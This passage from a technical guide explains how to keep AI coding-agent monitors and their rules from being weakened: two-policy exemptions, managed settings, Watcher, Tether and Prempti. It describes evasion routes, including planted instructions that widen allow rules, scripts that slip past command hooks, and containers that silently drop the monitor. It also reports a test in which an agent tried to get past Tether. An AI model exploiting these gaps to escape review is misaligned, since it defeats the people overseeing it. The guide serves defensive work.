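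Suppose the agent's settings allow `npm test` and `git push`, while the monitor's list exempts `npm test` and `cargo build`. The last command in the table deletes cloud infrastructure.

| Action | Agent's settings | Monitor's own rules | Result under inherited coverage | Result under two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Exempt | Runs unreviewed | Runs unreviewed |
| `git push` | Allow | Review | Runs unreviewed | Monitor reviews it |
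| `cargo build` | No rule | Exempt | Monitor reviews it | Monitor reviews it |
| `terraform destroy` | No rule | Review | Monitor reviews it | Monitor reviews it |

The two designs differ only on the push, but the difference grows if someone widens the settings. If a planted instruction adds an allow rule for every command, all four actions run unreviewed under inherited coverage, while the monitor still reviews the push and the deletion under two policies.

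If *A* is the set of actions that the agent's settings allow and *E* is the set that the monitor's own rules exempt, then:

**Unreviewed actions = *A* ∩ *E*, which is never larger than *E***

Whoever controls *E* therefore sets an upper limit on what can skip review, whatever happens to *A*.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) builds the same logic into a language for security policies. One policy can "require" another, and an action then runs only if both allow it. The paper proves in Lean that no added rule can override a refusal by the required policy. The proof covers refusing actions rather than reviewing them, but the two cases have the same structure.

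Existing products come close to this design. Turning on `classifyAllShell` in Claude Code removes almost every shell command from *E*. In Codex, according to OpenAI, administrators can write rules that forbid a command or require approval for it, but not rules that allow one. The strictest matching rule applies, so a user's rule allowing `git push` cannot override an administrator's rule requiring approval for it. With Auto-review on, the approval request should then go to the monitor. The administrator's rules cover only the commands they list.

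The two-policy rule requires extra reviews and someone to maintain the second list. It also achieves little if the agent can edit that list.

### Managed settings in Claude Code and Codex

Managed settings limit who can edit the rules. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that administrators can put a policy file in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, or deliver the policy through device management software or from Anthropic's servers.

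Users cannot override a managed value, but by default they can still add their own allow rules to the administrator's. The `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the administrator's, so no one else's allow rule can keep a command from the monitor. The setting also discards users' deny and ask rules, so the administrator has to copy any important ones into the managed policy.

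Claude Code mostly becomes stricter when a managed policy is damaged. It refuses to start if the policy file isn't valid JSON. If it can't read the list of deny rules, it doesn't apply the policy's allow rules either, so that permissions never take effect without the restrictions written beside them. However, if Claude Code lacks operating-system permission to read the file and no other administrator's policy is available, sessions start without that policy, and only the diagnostic commands and some non-interactive runs report the failure.

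An organisation with several managed policies may also enforce fewer of them than it expects. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others without warning, although the `/status` command lists the ones it skipped.

Administrators can use Codex's requirements file to forbid running it without approval requests or without a sandbox, and to make Auto-review compulsory. They can also require their own hooks and keep them running when a user has turned hooks off. Codex doesn't deliver the scripts that those hooks run, so administrators have to install them separately, preferably where the agent cannot write.

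Requirements that come from OpenAI's servers are less dependable than those in a local file, because Codex continues without them if it has no valid saved copy and cannot fetch a new one. A company that relies on server requirements should also install a local requirements file on each machine. It should not confuse requirements with managed defaults, which users can change during a session.

Neither system controls a developer who uses a different tool. Anthropic also points out that a developer with administrator rights can edit the managed policy file. Device management software can restore the file on a schedule, which limits how long such a change lasts but does not prevent it.

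### What "additions allowed" lets a user add

Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* describes three lock levels for settings in Watcher:

| Level | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| `modifiable` | Change the setting |
| `locked` | Nothing |
| `additions_allowed` | Add entries, but not change the administrator's |

Apollo Research's sample policy uses the third level for command rules. Whether this level is safe depends on what the user adds. Suppose an administrator's rule sends every `npm test` to a model for review. If a user adds a deny rule for `npm publish`, Watcher blocks more than before. If the user adds an allow rule for `npm test`, the administrator's rule may remain in the file unchanged but no longer have any effect.

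Watcher does not appear to treat added allow rules and added deny rules differently. Apollo Research shows how to lock the built-in rules for test and build commands so that a model grades these commands, but warns that developers can still approve them by adding an allow rule that takes precedence over the locked ones. Its remedy is to lock the whole list of rules, which also stops developers from adding deny rules.

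A level that accepted only restrictive additions would avoid this trade-off. Google's Gemini command-line agent already treats extensions this way.

Watcher's score thresholds have a similar problem. In Apollo Research's example, an administrator locks thresholds of 5 and 9 for all tools from outside servers, and a user sets both to 11 for one tool, which no score can reach because scores stop at 10. The result depends on which of Watcher's profiles the user selects:

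| Profile | Refers to a person at | Refuses at |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 9 |
| Auto | 11 (never) | 8 |
| Skip Permissions | 11 (never) | 11 (never) |

Locking the whole set of thresholds keeps the administrator's values in every profile.

Users can't change Watcher's enforcement mode through their own settings files, whether or not an administrator locks it. But the administrator's policy is stored in the user's home folder, at `~/.apollo_monitor/settings.yaml`, so a person or program that can write to that folder can change the mode on that machine. If the organisation distributes its policy through Watcher, the client replaces the edited file when it next fetches the policy, which it does every few minutes.

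### Tether checks what a command does

All these designs still depend on what the harness reports, which is the command and not its effects. Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, watches the command from below the harness. It handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files.
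2. It records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server.
3. It holds outgoing network requests until the policy permits them.
4. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks each against the policy.
5. It applies the file changes if the policy permits every action, and otherwise discards them.

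Tether also gives files security labels and updates them as data moves. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a company inventory labelled "Sensitive" and a report labelled "Public". The agent may upload the report. If it then copies the inventory over the report, the report becomes "Sensitive" and Tether blocks the upload. A list of permitted commands could not allow the first upload and block the second, because the command is the same both times.

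System calls don't show exactly how a program used the data it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. This avoids missing a leak but sometimes blocks harmless work.

The policy in the experiments has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved that it guarantees seven properties for any sequence of permitted actions, however long. Two of these are that data labelled "Secret" never reaches the agent and that the agent cannot modify protected system files unless the policy exempts them. If the protected files included the monitor's and the agent's settings, Tether should catch a script that tried to edit them. A monitor that reads only commands might miss such a script.

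The proofs cover the 11 kinds of action but not the translation from system calls, which Sistla and colleagues tested with randomly generated cases. The proofs also assume that an attacker cannot alter Tether or its policy. Tether therefore gives a monitor well-checked rules, but managed settings or a separate account would still have to protect them.

### How well Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They compared Tether with an open-source implementation of auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5. In a second test, they gave auto mode Tether's policy as written instructions.

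| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 5.7% |
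| LinuxArena | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 1.7% |

Tether has a large advantage on the first benchmark and a small one on the second, where auto mode with the policy missed two harmful sessions but blocked a smaller share of harmless ones. Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden in scripts.

The 100% applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of sessions on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require a model that can judge content. For example, if an agent writes malicious code in a file it may edit, the system calls look the same as for good code. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of sessions, respectively, by blocking background processes and database access altogether, but developers often need both.

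The false positive rates may also be higher in practice, because the researchers refined the policy using the benchmarks' own sessions and set the file labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. Someone would have to do this work for a new project. But 57 of the 74 false positives involved protected files or outside hosts that the task hadn't mentioned, which a cautious user might want to know about. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files among others.

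In a separate test, an AI agent tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing. They note that a fix to this kind of monitor removes a specific cause of failure, whereas a model with a revised prompt may still fail on similar cases. The tracing method slows commands considerably, and Tether can't yet read most encrypted web traffic.

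### Prempti checks what the agent says it will run

Prempti takes a simpler approach. It uses the rules engine of Falco, a security tool that the cloud computing foundation CNCF describes as a standard for monitoring containers and servers. Falco can observe system calls, but Prempti doesn't use that ability. Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti* that a hook sends each proposed tool call to Falco, which returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".

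If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but not the program's actions. For `npm test`, it would also receive only the command's text. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* recommends running Falco's system-call monitoring alongside Prempti on Linux.

Prempti's rules are separate from Claude Code's permission rules, and anyone on a team can read them. The default rules look for attempts to disable the agent's sandbox or plant new hooks. But Prempti runs under the user's account and stores custom rules in the user's home folder. According to Falco, while Prempti is running, it blocks the agent from directly editing its files or using the command that controls it. A script the agent starts could still get around these blocks, because Prempti does not see what the script does. Grasso says that Prempti is not a sandbox and that an agent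 might find a path the hook doesn't cover.

### Moving the monitor to another account or machine

An agent can't easily edit a monitor's files if another account on the machine owns them. The operating system then enforces the restriction on scripts the agent runs as well as on its own tools, provided the agent can't obtain administrator rights. A solo developer can do this too by keeping the rules in a system folder that can be changed only with an administrator password, which the agent can't enter.

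Containers, which package an environment with its own files and programs, offer more separation, but only if the monitor and agent are in different ones. Apollo Research's *Hardening dev containers* warns that its standard example runs Watcher and the coding agent as the same user in the same container. Any process there can stop Watcher, change the hooks or read Watcher's credentials. For untrusted projects, Apollo Research suggests several stronger measures:

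- Run Watcher in its own container, and give its credentials only to that container.
- Make an administrator account the owner of the hooks, and set the agent to accept only managed hooks.
- Let the agent's container send Watcher known hook events, but not use the rest of Watcher's controls.
- Remove administrator rights from the agent's container, along with any access to the software that manages the containers.

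Apollo Research offers these as guidance, not a finished template. The arrangement still depends on the host machine and on everyone who can change the container's image. Ordinary containers also share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that a Docker Sandbox avoids sharing the kernel by starting a lightweight virtual machine.

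Running an agent in a container can also remove its monitor by accident. A development container has its own home folder, so the Watcher client on the developer's machine isn't inside it. Apollo Research's *Dev containers* says that without extra setup, Watcher doesn't review or record agent sessions there, and that the user gets no warning.

Running the monitor separately from the agent protects it from tampering but doesn't let it see more of the agent's actions. If Codex passes on only its approval requests, Watcher still receives only those requests after it is moved to another machine. The events it receives also come from the environment it is supposed to distrust, so Watcher has to treat them as possibly false.

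The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it protects | Main cost | What it still trusts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | The monitor's coverage when someone widens the settings | More reviews and a second list | Everyone who can edit the monitor's list | Actions that both policies exempt |
| Managed settings | The rules | Users have to ask for changes | Administrators and the harness | Other tools, and developers with administrator rights |
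| Tether | Files and data, whatever command the agent uses | Slower commands, and labels for each project | The operating system and Tether's own tracing | Harmful content in permitted files |
| Prempti | A set of rules separate from the agent's | Writing and tuning rules | The user's account and the agent's hooks | What a program does once it starts |
| Separate account or container | The monitor's files and process | Setup and maintenance | The host and its administrators | Actions that the harness never reports |

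### Will the two policies drift apart?

The agent's and monitor's exemption lists will eventually disagree. For example, a team might start using a new build tool and update the agent's settings but not the monitor's. Under the two-policy rule, an action skips review only if both lists exempt it, so this mistake causes extra reviews rather than missed ones. An outdated exemption is more dangerous, but only if it remains in both lists.

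Copies of the same policy can also drift apart. Apollo Research warns that if a machine's file differs from the one saved on the server, Watcher judges the machine's actions by settings the machine doesn't have. OpenAI advises administrators to periodically compare local settings with the managed policy.

### Will more review mean more false alarms?

Some increase is likely. Real attacks are rare, so most of what even an accurate monitor blocks will be harmless. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor has Tether's overall results, catching every harmful session and blocking 4.7% of harmless ones. It would block about 48 of every 1,000 sessions, and 47 of those would be harmless.

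How often this interrupts people depends on what happens after a block. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, partly because refusals go back to the agent. Sending `git push` to such a monitor would usually cause a short wait without interrupting anyone. The monitor's own list can still exempt routine commands to reduce the number of reviews.

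### Who should control a developer's tools?

Developers have good reasons to object to rules they can't change, because they know their own projects and may have to wait for an administrator to make a change. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* acknowledges that developers get around security that slows them down.

The best approach is to lock as few rules as possible. An administrator can lock the rules for production systems and for the monitor's own settings, and let developers add restrictions and adjust the other rules. On a personal machine, the owner can do this alone, since the purpose is to keep the agent, not the owner, from changing the rules.

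### What if the locked policy is wrong?

Locking a monitor's rules also locks in any mistakes they contain. When an organisation distributes its policy through Watcher, saving a change sends it, along with any mistakes in it, to every machine.

A rule can also have effects its author didn't expect. Anthropic's example is `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which removes the rules that let Claude Cowork write to a user's chosen folders. In sessions that require approval before edits, Cowork can't show the approval prompt, so every write fails until an administrator adds a rule for those folders.

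A monitor's own exemptions may also be too broad. By default, Watcher approves common test commands and edits to ordinary source files without grading them, so an agent can change a test and run it with no model reviewing either step. The agent could still do this if those defaults were locked.

Mathematical proof only partly solves this problem. Sistla and colleagues can prove that their policy keeps secret data from the agent, but someone still has to label the right files as secret. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux security system, took about five years to develop.

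Testing a policy before enforcing it catches some errors. Prempti and Watcher have modes that record decisions without blocking anything. Apollo Research's *Let engineers move fast* suggests checking whether a proposed rule would have caught last month's real failures. Watcher also keeps every saved version of the policy. Organisations that host Watcher themselves can supply the policy from a file that Watcher's administrators can't edit in the web interface, so that each change goes through the same review as the company's code.

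Logs help people find mistakes later. OpenAI (2026) exports Codex's approval decisions, tool results and network blocks to its security team, and an AI system uses these records to help explain alerts. A record of approvals doesn't necessarily show when someone changed the rules behind them, so an organisation should check that its logs include both approvals and rule changes.

### Questions to ask about a monitor

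- Who can write the monitor's rules, and can the agent's account write to the same files?
- Which actions does the monitor never receive, and can a new allow rule in the agent's settings add to them?
- If users can add rules to a locked policy, can an added rule override the administrator's?
- Does the monitor see what a command does or only its text?
- What happens to the agent's actions when the monitor stops or can't load its policy?
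- Which sessions run without the monitor, for example in containers, in the cloud or in another tool?
- Does anyone review a change to the settings before it takes effect, and does a log outside the agent's reach record who made it?
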